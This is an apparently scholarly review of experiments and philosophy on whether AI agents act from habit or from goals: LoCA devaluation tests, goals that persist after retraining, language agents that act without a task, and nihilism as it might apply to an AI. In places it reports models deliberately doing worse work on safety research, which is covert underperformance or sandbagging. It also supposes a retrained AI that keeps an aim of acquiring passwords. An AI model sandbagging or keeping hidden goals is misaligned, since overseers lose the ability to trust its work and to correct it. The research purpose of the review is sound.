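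The Sokoban agent has been shown to meet only one of Dolan and Dayan's two conditions for goal-directed action. It acts on predictions of what its moves will lead to, but the experiments did not test whether it would stop if a target became worthless. If filling a target no longer brought a reward but the puzzle looked the same, the agent's input would not show the change. The network would presumably keep finding clever routes to the target, which would be a case of habitual goal selection.

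### A devaluation test for reinforcement-learning agents

An agent trained on one fixed set of rewards faces a harder problem when those rewards change. Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, is the closest thing to an outcome devaluation test for such agents. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) based it on neuroscience experiments that distinguish planning from model-free learning.

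The agent moves around an environment with two targets, one worth 4 points and the other 2. Future points count for only slightly less than immediate ones, so the 4-point target is the better choice from almost everywhere. That target sits inside a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Once the agent has learned to collect the 4 points, the experimenter cuts the target's value to 1 and starts every training episode inside the zone. The agent can learn that the target has lost value, but it never revisits the places where it would need to choose the other target.

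The experimenter then pauses learning and starts the agent at points all over the environment. From most of these points, the agent should now head for the other target, which is still worth 2. Pausing learning serves the same purpose as withholding pellets in an extinction test.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this test in a small grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. They compared a model-free learner with three planners that each learned a model of the grid and stored a value for every square. All three planners learned the original task about equally well.

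- One planner used its model to update the values of squares chosen at random from the whole grid. The news about the devalued target therefore spread to squares it had not visited recently, and it switched to the 2-point target.
- The model-free learner kept heading for the devalued target and collected 1 point where it had once collected 4.
- Another planner updated the value of only the square it was on. During the devaluation phase it was always inside the zone, so the values elsewhere stayed out of date.
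- The last planner predicted two steps ahead at a time. Its predictions assumed that it would behave as it had during training, so outside the zone they still described an agent on its way to the old target.

The two flawed planners did worse than the model-free learner. They mostly moved back and forth without reaching either target, so they usually earned nothing. The planner that updated only its current square probably did this because its values didn't match at the edge of the zone. Squares inside had taken on the new, lower value, while squares outside still had values based on 4 points. Every step towards the target then looked worse than a step back, but the old values kept the agent nearby.

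The model-free learner carried on as before, as the habit model predicts. The flawed planners had revised only some of their values, so they wavered between actions instead of persisting. An AI that concluded its goals were worthless might fail in either way if that conclusion reached only part of what controls its behavior.

The original experiments showed how a feature that helps in training can hurt later. Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much extra training each method needed before it reliably chose the right target. They tested each method at regular intervals, multiplied the share of failed runs by the number of training steps since the last test, and summed the results. A score of 0 means the agent adapted as soon as it learned about the change. A planner that recalculated all its values scored 0, even when it had learned its model slowly, while Q-learning, a common model-free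 method, scored 39,520.

A simpler planner that predicted one step at a time scored 1,680, while versions that predicted two and five steps at once scored 24,870 and 34,770. Higher scores mean worse adaptation. The multi-step versions learned the second task faster than the one-step planner when they started from scratch, so developers who chose a method by how fast it learned a single task would have picked the one that adapted worst.

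Several well-known deep-learning systems from 2019 and 2020 also did poorly. MuZero, a DeepMind system that mastered board games and Atari video games by planning with a learned model, was tested on a task where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. Its best score was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a model-free method (lower is better). Without the earlier training, MuZero took longer than the model-free method to learn the task, so it had carried over something useful from that training, but it still fell well short of adapting immediately. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to MuZero's stored values, which it updated only for situations it had visited.

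Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn a model of the world from images. Each controlled a jointed arm whose tip had to reach one of two targets. Neither adapted when the better target lost value. DreamerV2 failed because its model kept overestimating the reward for reaching that target. Such systems store past experience in a replay buffer and keep training on samples from it, and the old samples still showed a reward of 4 for the devalued target.

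Emptying the buffer before the devaluation phase let DreamerV2 predict the correct reward for the devalued target, but left it with no recent experience of anywhere else. Its predictions for the rest of the environment became badly wrong, including those for the target it should have switched to. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training a neural network on new cases can overwrite what it learned from old ones.

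Both failures came from the planner's wrong predictions, so neither is a habit in the strict sense. With the old samples in the buffer, the model still predicted too much reward at the target, so the devaluation had not fully worked. An experimenter who looked only at behavior could miss this, just as one could wrongly assume that every participant has stopped wanting a snack. Once the buffer was emptied, the model no longer predicted the alternative correctly. A planner with correct predictions might have switched in either case.

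A later fix supports this interpretation. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed how the system discards old experience. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest samples when it is full, wherever they came from. The new buffer discards old samples only from the neighborhood of each new one, so fresh experience of the devalued target replaces outdated experience of it and leaves memories of other places intact.

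A separate network learns to give similar codes to situations one action apart, and these codes determine what counts as a neighborhood. With this buffer, a deep-learning version of Dyna could adapt to the changed reward, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better than before. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues trained the separate network at the start on random movements, which they note may not cover enough of a more complicated environment.

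LoCA differs from a change of goal because the devalued target still gives some reward and a better one is always available. The agent also has to learn about the change by updating its weights or its stored experience, which a deployed network with frozen weights can't do.

### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

LoCA changes the value of one outcome within a task, but developers often train an agent for one purpose and then train it further for another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated what happens to the first purpose.

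Brown and Young's agents saw each maze as an image and moved one square at a time. Every episode took place in a new maze containing a goal object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it. The researchers first trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave another 96 agents and a total of 108 for the main analysis. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and used PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

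The experimenters placed each trained agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes each. Some objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained on. Training had rewarded each agent for reaching one kind of object at a time, which did not determine how it should choose between two others, so its choices could easily have been erratic.

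The agents' preferences were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. (This figure also covers agents from a larger set of 298, some of which trained with decoy objects in the maze.) Shape usually influenced the agents more than color, and crosses influenced them most.

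Agents also kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. One agent was trained to reach a blue diamond and then a cross of another color. Afterwards it favored crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. Across the two-stage agents, features unique to the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

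Brown and Young explain this with a simple model of how training changes an agent's preferences. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the whole object reaches a ceiling, c. If all features are equally noticeable and don't affect one another, each of the goal's two features changes by

(c − v) / 2

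where v is the object's value before that stage of training. Suppose c is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 2 each. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 2 each, and leaves blue and diamond where they were. The blue diamond is still worth 4, as much as the goal the agent has just been training on.

The old goal can even come out ahead if the two goals share a feature. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 2. A red cross is then already worth 2, so it needs only 2 more points to reach the ceiling. Red rises to 3 and cross to 1. The red cross is now worth 4, but the red diamond is worth 5. In the model, the probability of reaching object A rather than object B or neither is

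e^A / (e^A + e^B + 1)

where A and B stand for the objects' values. With both objects in a maze, this agent would go to the old goal about 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the new one.

The trained networks were more complicated than this example because some features stood out more than others and training on one feature could affect the value of another. The full model allows for both. As predicted, when two goals shared a feature, that feature grew stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it would have without the earlier training.

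The full model correctly predicted the agents' preferences in about 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, although order made a clear difference for some goals that shared a feature.

These agents kept heading for the same target, but they worked out a new route each time instead of repeating a fixed response. A rat that presses a lever can repeat much the same movement every time, but the route to a blue diamond is different in each new maze. An agent that had only learned to go left and then up would hit a wall. To reach the diamond more often than another object, it has to choose its moves according to where the diamond is and how the corridors run.

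That makes the result more relevant to a capable AI than a persistent lever press would be. If early training had taught such an AI to acquire passwords, later training on other work might leave intact both that aim and the ability to pursue it in unfamiliar systems. But the maze agents are very different from such an AI. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network and one training algorithm, and they trained each agent only once.

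The agents have consistent preferences and can satisfy them in new mazes, but this doesn't show that they have goals in the sense of predicting reaching the object or evaluating it. A network might instead have learned a general rule for moving towards diamonds, which would work in most mazes without any representation of the outcome. Distinguishing these possibilities would take a devaluation test or the kind of internal analysis that Bush and colleagues carried out.

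Brown and Young's second stage was not a devaluation test, because it never made the first goal worthless. Unless the old object happened to serve as a decoy, it was missing from the new mazes, so the agent had no chance to learn that reaching it no longer brought a reward. This makes the persistence less surprising.

The model also predicts that the old goal would weaken if the object appeared in later training as a decoy that earns no reward. The updates would lower the values of the object's features, and the effect would be stronger the more often the agent would choose the object. This would mean that developers can remove an unwanted goal through further training only if that training includes situations in which the agent would still pursue it.

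Such retraining would not reveal whether the agent had been goal-directed, because it changes the behavior directly. A better test would mark each object with its current value and vary the marks from maze to maze during training, except that diamonds would always carry the mark for full value. The experimenter would then freeze the weights and mark a diamond as worthless for the first time. An agent that turned away would be using the object's current value, while one that still found its way to the diamond through an unfamiliar maze would be pursuing the goal out of habit.

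## Devaluation-like tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent usually receives its task as text, so an experimenter can delete or swap the task without changing the weights or the rest of the input. In such tests, agents often take whatever step the situation suggests, even when they have no task or the step doesn't serve the task they have. Small models do this more often the longer they train, much as rats can become less sensitive to devaluation with practice. But these tests differ from devaluation because they remove or replace the task rather than make its outcome worthless, and other experiments suggest that goals do influence what these agents do.

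### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 snapshots of partly finished tasks from three text-based environments. In ALFWorld an agent moves household objects, in ScienceWorld it does simple experiments, and in WebShop it buys products that meet a customer's requirements. The researchers replaced each task description with "xxxx" but kept the record of earlier actions, the current surroundings and the available actions. The agent could then either act or ask the user a question.

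Five models responded to each snapshot ten times. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, acted instead of asking for the missing information in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, acted in more than 90% of its responses in all three.

GPT-5.6-Sol was much more likely to act when the next step was obvious. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has an obvious next step, while one that has only picked up the phone must still choose where to take it. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step and in 28.9% when there wasn't. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2% and 1.8%. The difference was smaller in WebShop, and the Qwen models acted almost equally often in ScienceWorld with and without an obvious next step.

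This looks like a situation triggering a response, but the agents may also have been guessing the goal. Liu and colleagues removed every copy of the task's wording but left in the names of objects and the steps already completed. An agent that knew the task had taken those steps, so they carry information about it. Someone who found themselves in front of a safe with a phone in their hand, and no memory of why, could reasonably guess that the phone belongs in the safe.

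In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, inferred from its own recent selection of grey curtains that the customer must want grey, and bought them. That selection was weak evidence of what the customer wanted, but the model was still reasoning about a goal.

Guessing is harder to defend when an agent's reasoning shows that information is missing and the agent could ask for it. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning mentioned the missing requirements in 920 of 960 actions, and a grading model judged that all 920 depended on the missing details. GPT-5.6-Sol's analysis mentioned the problem in fewer than 3% of its actions, but the model typically returned only about a hundred characters of analysis, so its reasoning may have covered the problem more often than the returned text shows.

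Agents also failed tasks because they did not ask for clarification. Liu and colleagues ran whole episodes in which the task description was incomplete or contradictory and the agent could ask for the original. In 82.2% of these episodes, the agent never asked. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 84% of ScienceWorld tasks with full descriptions but only 52% with damaged ones. In 62 episodes it failed with the damaged description but succeeded with the full one, and in 59 of these it had asked nothing.

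### Repeating an action after the task changes

To see how training affects this behavior, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make recorded responses more likely. The full task description was always present during training. They trained each model separately for each environment, on about 1,500 examples, and used each example four or five times.

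Liu and colleagues paused at intervals to test the models on swapped tasks. Suppose a customer wants a blue jacket and the recorded agent clicks "blue". The test keeps the page and history the same but changes the customer's request to red. A model that still clicks "blue" has persisted with the old action. They built 458 such cases and replayed them in the environments to confirm that the new task was still possible and that the old action was wrong for it.

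Persistence rose as training went on. These are the percentages of ALFWorld responses that repeated the old action:

| Model | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 2.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |

Across the seven models and three environments, persistence increased in 20 of 21 combinations. The exception was the smallest Qwen model in WebShop, where it fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, because responses without a readable action count as not persisting, and untrained models may produce more of them. But persistence also rose between update 20 and update 800 in the same 20 combinations.

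The resemblance to overtraining in rats is fairly close, because in both cases more practice in an unchanged situation made the learner less responsive to a change in what it should do. The models still usually responded to the change. Even after 800 updates, only Ministral-8B in ALFWorld repeated the old action in more than half of its responses.

The training also differed. Rats earn food by pressing, whereas supervised fine-tuning involves no reward and strengthens whatever response the record contains. Fine-tuning is therefore closer to Miller's theory of habits without values than to learning with cached values. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence. Both methods fit the training data equally well, so training does not require the model to check the task.

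Reward training produced the same pattern as imitation in Qwen3-4B, the only model tested this way. Persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop.

Liu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a network draws on each part of its input as it writes. During fine-tuning, the models' attention to the task description generally fell and their attention to the current surroundings rose. This alone doesn't show that the task mattered less, because information about the task can reach the output through later parts of the input. The swapped tasks are better evidence because they test what the model does.

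Rats that work for two foods often stay goal-directed, so more varied training might also reduce persistence in agents. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, with about as many passes through the data as before. Its final persistence in ALFWorld was 7.2%, half what it was after training on ALFWorld alone. Persistence in the other two environments was only slightly lower than with separate training, and in all three it was still higher than at the start.

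### Stating the new task and doing the old one

Training a model to restate its task before it acts did not stop persistence from rising. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on GPT-5.4 solutions in which every response began this way, and persistence still rose between update 20 and update 800 in all three environments.

In one test, the model was holding a phone beside a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer, as in the old record. The safe was reachable, and the researchers verified a seven-step solution that began with walking to it. Training had evidently taught the model to state the task but had not ensured that its next action would follow from that statement.

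The test covers only one action, so the mistake may not be permanent. An agent that puts a phone in the wrong drawer can take it out again, and an agent in WebShop can correct a wrong color until it clicks "buy".

A different training method did reduce persistence. It compares how surprising the model finds the same recorded response under the original task and under a similar but different one. If L is the average surprise per token, or fragment of text, the comparison is a ratio:

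ρ = L(replacement task) / L(original task)

The method records this ratio before fine-tuning, as ρ₀, and adds a penalty to the training loss if the ratio later falls below it:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose the response "click blue" starts with a surprise of 2 when the customer wants blue and 3 when the customer wants red, so the starting ratio ρ₀ is 1.5. After some ordinary fine-tuning, the surprises might fall to 0.2 and 0.22, which means the model gives "click blue" a high probability almost regardless of the request. The ratio has dropped to 1.1, and the penalty is about 0.09. Avoiding the penalty requires keeping the ratio from falling, so "click blue" has to stay more surprising when the customer wants red.

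With this penalty, Qwen3-8B persisted less than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Its average success on kinds of tasks it had not trained on also rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Two other models improved by similar or slightly smaller amounts. The replacement tasks had to resemble the originals, since random ones made little difference. A related method for reward training lowered Qwen3-4B's final persistence in WebShop from 34.8% to 28.4%, still far above its starting level.

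Much like the constantly changing rewards that Wang's team used, the penalty gives the model a reason to use information about its goal.

### Why a swapped task is not a devalued one

In a devaluation test, a rat knows what the lever produces but no longer wants it. An agent whose task reads "xxxx" is in a different situation because it has not been told what to produce. An agent with a swapped task has a new goal that is still worth achieving, and the old action is a mistake. This is more like the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which the correct keys changed.

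A closer test would work like the message from the customer who no longer needs her records moved. It would leave the original task in place, so the agent would have no new task to misread.

Most of the evidence about training also comes from small models. Within the Qwen family, the 32-billion-parameter model persisted about as much as the smaller ones, so size alone didn't reduce persistence in this range. GPT-5.6-Sol was run only on the tests without a usable task, which can't show how its training produced its behavior. Liu and colleagues say they can't fully explain why training shifts models towards relying on their surroundings.

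### Changing what success brings

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) came closer to varying the value of an outcome. They asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted the models' other choices about 94% of the time.

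Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese as entries for a competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

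Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without it, so the models could have done better. The models had consistent preferences between outcomes, but these preferences did not affect how well they worked.

Habit isn't needed to explain this result, even though the models behaved like a rat that presses a lever equally hard for food it likes and food it doesn't. The low-ranked outcomes were often still good ones, since saving lives in a less favored country still saves lives. The models had also never learned that good essays bring about such outcomes, so there was no practiced link between action and outcome to test. And the request for a good essay was a reason to write one whatever the sponsor did. The result shows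 that a model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to what motivates its work, so an experimenter who persuades a model to rank an outcome lower can't assume that its effort will fall.

When winning would fund something harmful, however, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause. The models may have weighed the consequences, but the worse work could also be a trained reaction to harmful content, because Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that worse work by one of its models was associated with ethical doubts, though the company did not find the exact cause.

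### Persistence within a single session

Agents can also get stuck during one conversation or game, while their weights stay fixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, suggest sorting such effects by whether they persist in a new conversation. If a tendency disappears, the earlier text was producing it, and if it remains, it is in the weights. A habit from training should persist, although it may need the right cue to appear.

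In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, a model picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more than 90% of the time.

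GPT-5 mostly repeated a potion whose recipe it had already found, so it kept succeeding. Claude kept choosing the first potion on the list even though only 7% of its attempts worked. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen's repetition rate from 94% to 69% but did not lower GPT-5's.

Molinaro and colleagues also used a fishing game that other researchers had designed to study why people don't give up on goals. Players earned a point for each net they filled with one kind of animal. They could switch to another kind at any time, but switching emptied the net. The number of each animal on offer kept changing, so switching was sometimes the better choice despite the loss.

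The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0. People averaged 3.2, so they held on too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were similar to people, and GPT-5 held on longer, at 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its starting goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored −1.7, so it switched too early.

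The five models' results differ too much to suggest a general tendency to persist. The goals in this game also kept their value, so a model that persisted was only overlooking a better one. Each model's input included its previous choices, so it may have copied its own pattern. That repetition would ignore value, but it would come from the text of the current session rather than from long practice.

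In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior in one answer carries over to the next. They gave three open models series of questions and recorded whether each answer was a refusal, was false, or flattered the user's opinion. For each behavior, they added the probability that it would continue if it had just occurred to the probability that it would stay absent if it had not. The sum is 1 if the last answer makes no difference.

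Refusals carried over most, with sums of 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions. The models refused the next question about 90% of the time after a refusal, and about a third of the time after an answer. The sums were 1.14 and 1.33 for flattery, and 1.12 and 1.13 for false answers. Patterns of activity inside the models were also more clearly separated between refusing and answering than between true and false answers.

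Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. This makes the figures hard to interpret, since even a model with no memory might refuse two questions in a row because both were dangerous. Carry-over weakened when the researchers shuffled the topics. Persistence may depend on a stable context, as habits do in rats, or neighboring questions may just no longer have had much in common. Asking the same question after a refusal and after an ordinary answer would separate these explanations.

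### Working styles that survive fine-tuning

Some tendencies survive a fresh start. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) profiled how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. They classified 23 aspects of each model's behavior, including when it asked the user questions, whether it stated its assumptions, and when it searched the web. A profile based on half of the tasks usually identified the same model on the other half.

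The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, on Claude Opus 5's work to make it behave more like Claude. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, its similarity to Claude barely changed, from 0.604 to 0.601 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.607 with training to prefer Claude's responses to its own. Its similarity to the original Gemma stayed above 0.9 in both cases.

Instructions changed some behaviors far more than others. The researchers asked Gemma to adopt its rarest behavior on each of the 23 aspects. When told to use plenty of decorative symbols, Gemma went from doing so in 3% of cases to 97%. But across all aspects, the requested behavior rose only from 3.3% to 21.5% on average.

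Despite the study's name, these are working styles, not habits in the technical sense. Nobody tested whether the model would stop asking questions or searching the web once the results were made worthless. A style may also persist because it still works, or because the fine-tuning was too light. Only one model was fine-tuned, and its target was the model it least resembled. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could substantially change small models' behavior, so these results don't show that trained behavior generally resists further training.

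Song and colleagues also asked 14 models how they usually behave. The models' answers matched their most common behavior on only 51% of the aspects, compared with 33% for random answers. So an agent's description of its own behavior is weak evidence of what it will do, even on a neutral subject such as when it searches the web.

### Evidence that agents use their goals

Early tests found little evidence that language models could plan. In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues gave GPT-4 and seven other models written versions of planning experiments, some similar in design to LoCA, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one, a door from a lobby leads through a series of rooms to $10, and another leads to $50. The model then reads that it was placed partway along the first route and found $100 at the end. To choose the correct door from the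 lobby, it has to combine the new amount with what it read earlier about the route.

Across all the problems, the models often invented routes that didn't exist or went round in circles. These results are now mainly of historical interest, as all eight models are long out of date. They were also never good evidence of habit, because the models had only read about the rooms and had no practised route to fall back on, so a wrong answer showed poor planning.

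Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated what a model can do from how much of that ability it applies to a goal. Their measure compares its actual result with the result of acting at random and with the result it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, whose heights it could only measure imprecisely. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, careful use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness score is then 2/3, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choices. Most of the models available in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when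 measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

A high score doesn't rule out habit, because this measure never makes the tower worthless. Everitt and colleagues also counted rebuilding a fallen tower as a sign of goal-directedness. If the tower no longer mattered, rebuilding it would instead suggest a habit. They noticed a similar problem with counting a model's measurements, since a language model can get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output without purpose.

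Evidence from inside a model is more direct. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids containing walls towards a goal square. The researchers trained small networks to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. These networks located the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

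About 82% of the model's moves were the best available on the map decoded from its activity. More than half of its mistakes in the real grid would also have been correct on that map, so many of its errors seem to have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from ignoring the goal. After the model had finished reasoning, the researchers could also predict its next move from its activity 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

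This suggests that not everything such an agent does is a response to cues, but it doesn't show how the agent chooses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity directly, its choices changed only if they intervened at every layer at once, so they have not established that the decoded map guides its moves.

Another of their experiments came close to a devaluation test. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, and the model collected it in only 17% of runs. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model had adjusted to the key's loss of value without further training.

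The model had not spent weeks collecting keys in this game beforehand, so a well-practised response might have been harder to stop. Even in the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, the detours are a small example of training continuing to influence an agent's behavior after the reason for that behavior has gone.

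## Whether concluding that a goal is worthless devalues it

In the rat experiments, illness or a full stomach lowers the value of the reward. In an AI that concluded its goals were worthless, an argument would have to lower the value of those goals. Arguments can evidently do this in some cases, since people usually stop caring about something once they decide it is pointless. But rats sometimes act on a reward's new value only after tasting it again, and people often react in ways that contradict their sincerely stated beliefs. In a language model, the effect also depends heavily on whether the conclusion is text in one conversation or part of the weights.

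### Why belief in nihilism might weaken people's concerns

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2015), in *If Nothing Matters*, asks what would happen to someone who came to believe in nihilism, which he defines as the view that nothing is good or bad and that nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything. Kahane does not argue that nihilism is true. He also sets aside what a nihilist ought to do, because if nothing matters there is nothing anyone ought to do, and no reason even for despair. He asks only what the belief would cause, and he argues as follows:

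1. A person can go on as before only if they keep roughly the concerns they have now.
2. To believe in nihilism is to believe that every claim that something is good or bad is false, including all the claims of this kind that the person used to accept.
3. Someone who comes to believe in nihilism will therefore lose their particular beliefs about value, such as the belief that suffering is bad.
4. People's concerns, and the actions that follow from them, change fairly closely in step with their beliefs about value.
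5. In particular, when people care about something because they think it valuable and then decide that it is worthless, they normally stop caring about it.
6. So someone who comes to believe in nihilism will probably stop caring about most, or at least many, of the things they now value.
7. It is therefore very unlikely that they would go on as before.

Kahane argues that people who came to believe that nothing matters would stop believing that particular things matter. Similarly, if we tried to persuade someone that witches never existed and they still believed that a certain neighbor was a witch, we would conclude that we had failed. When people hold inconsistent beliefs, it is usually because they haven't noticed the conflict, and the conflict between "nothing matters" and "suffering matters" is hard to overlook. The philosopher Jonas Olson thinks people could accept in a seminar that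 morality is a myth and keep their moral beliefs everywhere else. Kahane replies that nihilism is harder to confine to the seminar room, because if nothing matters, it doesn't matter whether the argument is sound, or when and why anyone leaves the room.

Kahane illustrates the claim that concern follows belief with a bird-watcher who suddenly finds the hobby completely pointless and is unlikely to go on caring about it. He allows for exceptions such as weakness of will, since he needs the link to hold only in most cases, or even just many. He suggests that beliefs about value may produce concerns directly, or that people may have a standing desire for whatever is good, which has no effect until they believe that a particular thing is good. Either way, the concern would fade without the belief. Kahane says that anyone who wants to avoid his conclusion would have to hold that beliefs about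 value make no difference to what people care about, which he finds deeply implausible. He thinks even a strong suspicion that nothing matters would have some effect.

The bird-watching example is weaker evidence about nihilism than about the judgment that particular things are worthless. A bird-watcher who loses interest has other ways to spend a Saturday, which may help draw them away, whereas a nihilist has no better option. Kahane sees no reason why the link between belief and concern should weaken when a person loses all their values at once, but examples in which only one thing loses its value can't show whether he is right. An AI that judged only its assigned goals to be worthless would be closer to the bird-watcher, and the fifth step alone would be enough to predict that it would lose interest in them.

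But that step describes human psychology, which an AI might not share. Training could teach a network to discuss value and to carry out tasks without making either depend on the other. Zhou and Ackerman promised models that a winning essay would fund a particular outcome, and the models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly than for outcomes they had ranked low. So although Kahane finds it implausible that people's beliefs about value make no difference, this is a serious possibility for language models.

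### The view that people would go on as before

Many philosophers have expected nihilism to change very little. Thomas Nagel wrote that people carry on just as before, even after becoming convinced that "the reasons have given out". Colin McGinn thought that our desires and ambitions are "resilient enough to take care of themselves". On this view, people can have concerns without thinking they are justified.

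J. L. Mackie, who argued that there are no objective values, wrote that their absence "is not a good reason for abandoning subjective concern". Kahane objects that if there are no reasons at all, there is no good reason to keep one's concerns either. But Mackie conceded that people who stop believing in objective values may, at least temporarily, care less and lose some of their "sense of purpose". So he and Kahane disagree more about how long the effect of the belief would last than about its immediate effect.

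R. M. Hare thought that the fear of nihilism rested on a confusion about words. In his essay *Nothing Matters*, a young Swiss guest reads Camus and despairs because he has concluded that nothing matters. Hare asks him what the word "matters" is for, and suggests that we use it to express concern, which is always somebody's concern. The guest admits that he is concerned about many things, and Hare reports that the crisis ended there. Kahane replies that Hare may have been wrong about what the word means. If people who say that suffering matters mean that it matters regardless of how anyone feels about it, then the guest's own concerns don't answer his question.

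If Hare was right, an AI that said that nothing mattered would be mistaken as long as it still had concerns, and someone could correct it by pointing them out. To do so, they would need a way to tell a concern from a habit. An agent that keeps renewing its access to a server may care about having access, or it may only be responding to a notice that the access is about to expire.

Williams (2023), in *Moral Nihilism*, gives a reason why some concerns might survive. He discusses an example from Edward Elliott and Jessica Isserow in which Alice is deciding whether to help Bob carry a sofa upstairs. Alice wants to do the right thing, whatever it is, but she also wants to help Bob because he is her friend. If she came to believe that no act is right or wrong, she could no longer satisfy the first desire, but she could still satisfy the second. Elliott and Isserow accept this, but think she would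 lose the warm feeling of having acted rightly and her sense of being a good person. Williams argues that she could keep even these if she values being helpful, honest and kind.

This debate is only about morality, whereas Kahane's nihilist also thinks friendship is worthless. Alice might still want to help Bob if she cares about him directly, but Kahane's argument applies to her if she cares because she thinks friendship is valuable. The same distinction matters for an AI, which could pursue an outcome because it judges the outcome good, or without making that judgement.

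Kahane replies to the objection that error theorists, who hold that all moral claims are false, live much like everyone else. He points out that most of them reject only morality and still think that other things matter. Those who go further may say, even sincerely, that nothing matters without fully believing it. And people whom nihilism had led to live for pleasure or stay in bed would be unlikely to publish papers about it. Kahane adds that if true nihilists did go on as before, his argument would still be valid, but a widely held view of human psychology would be false.

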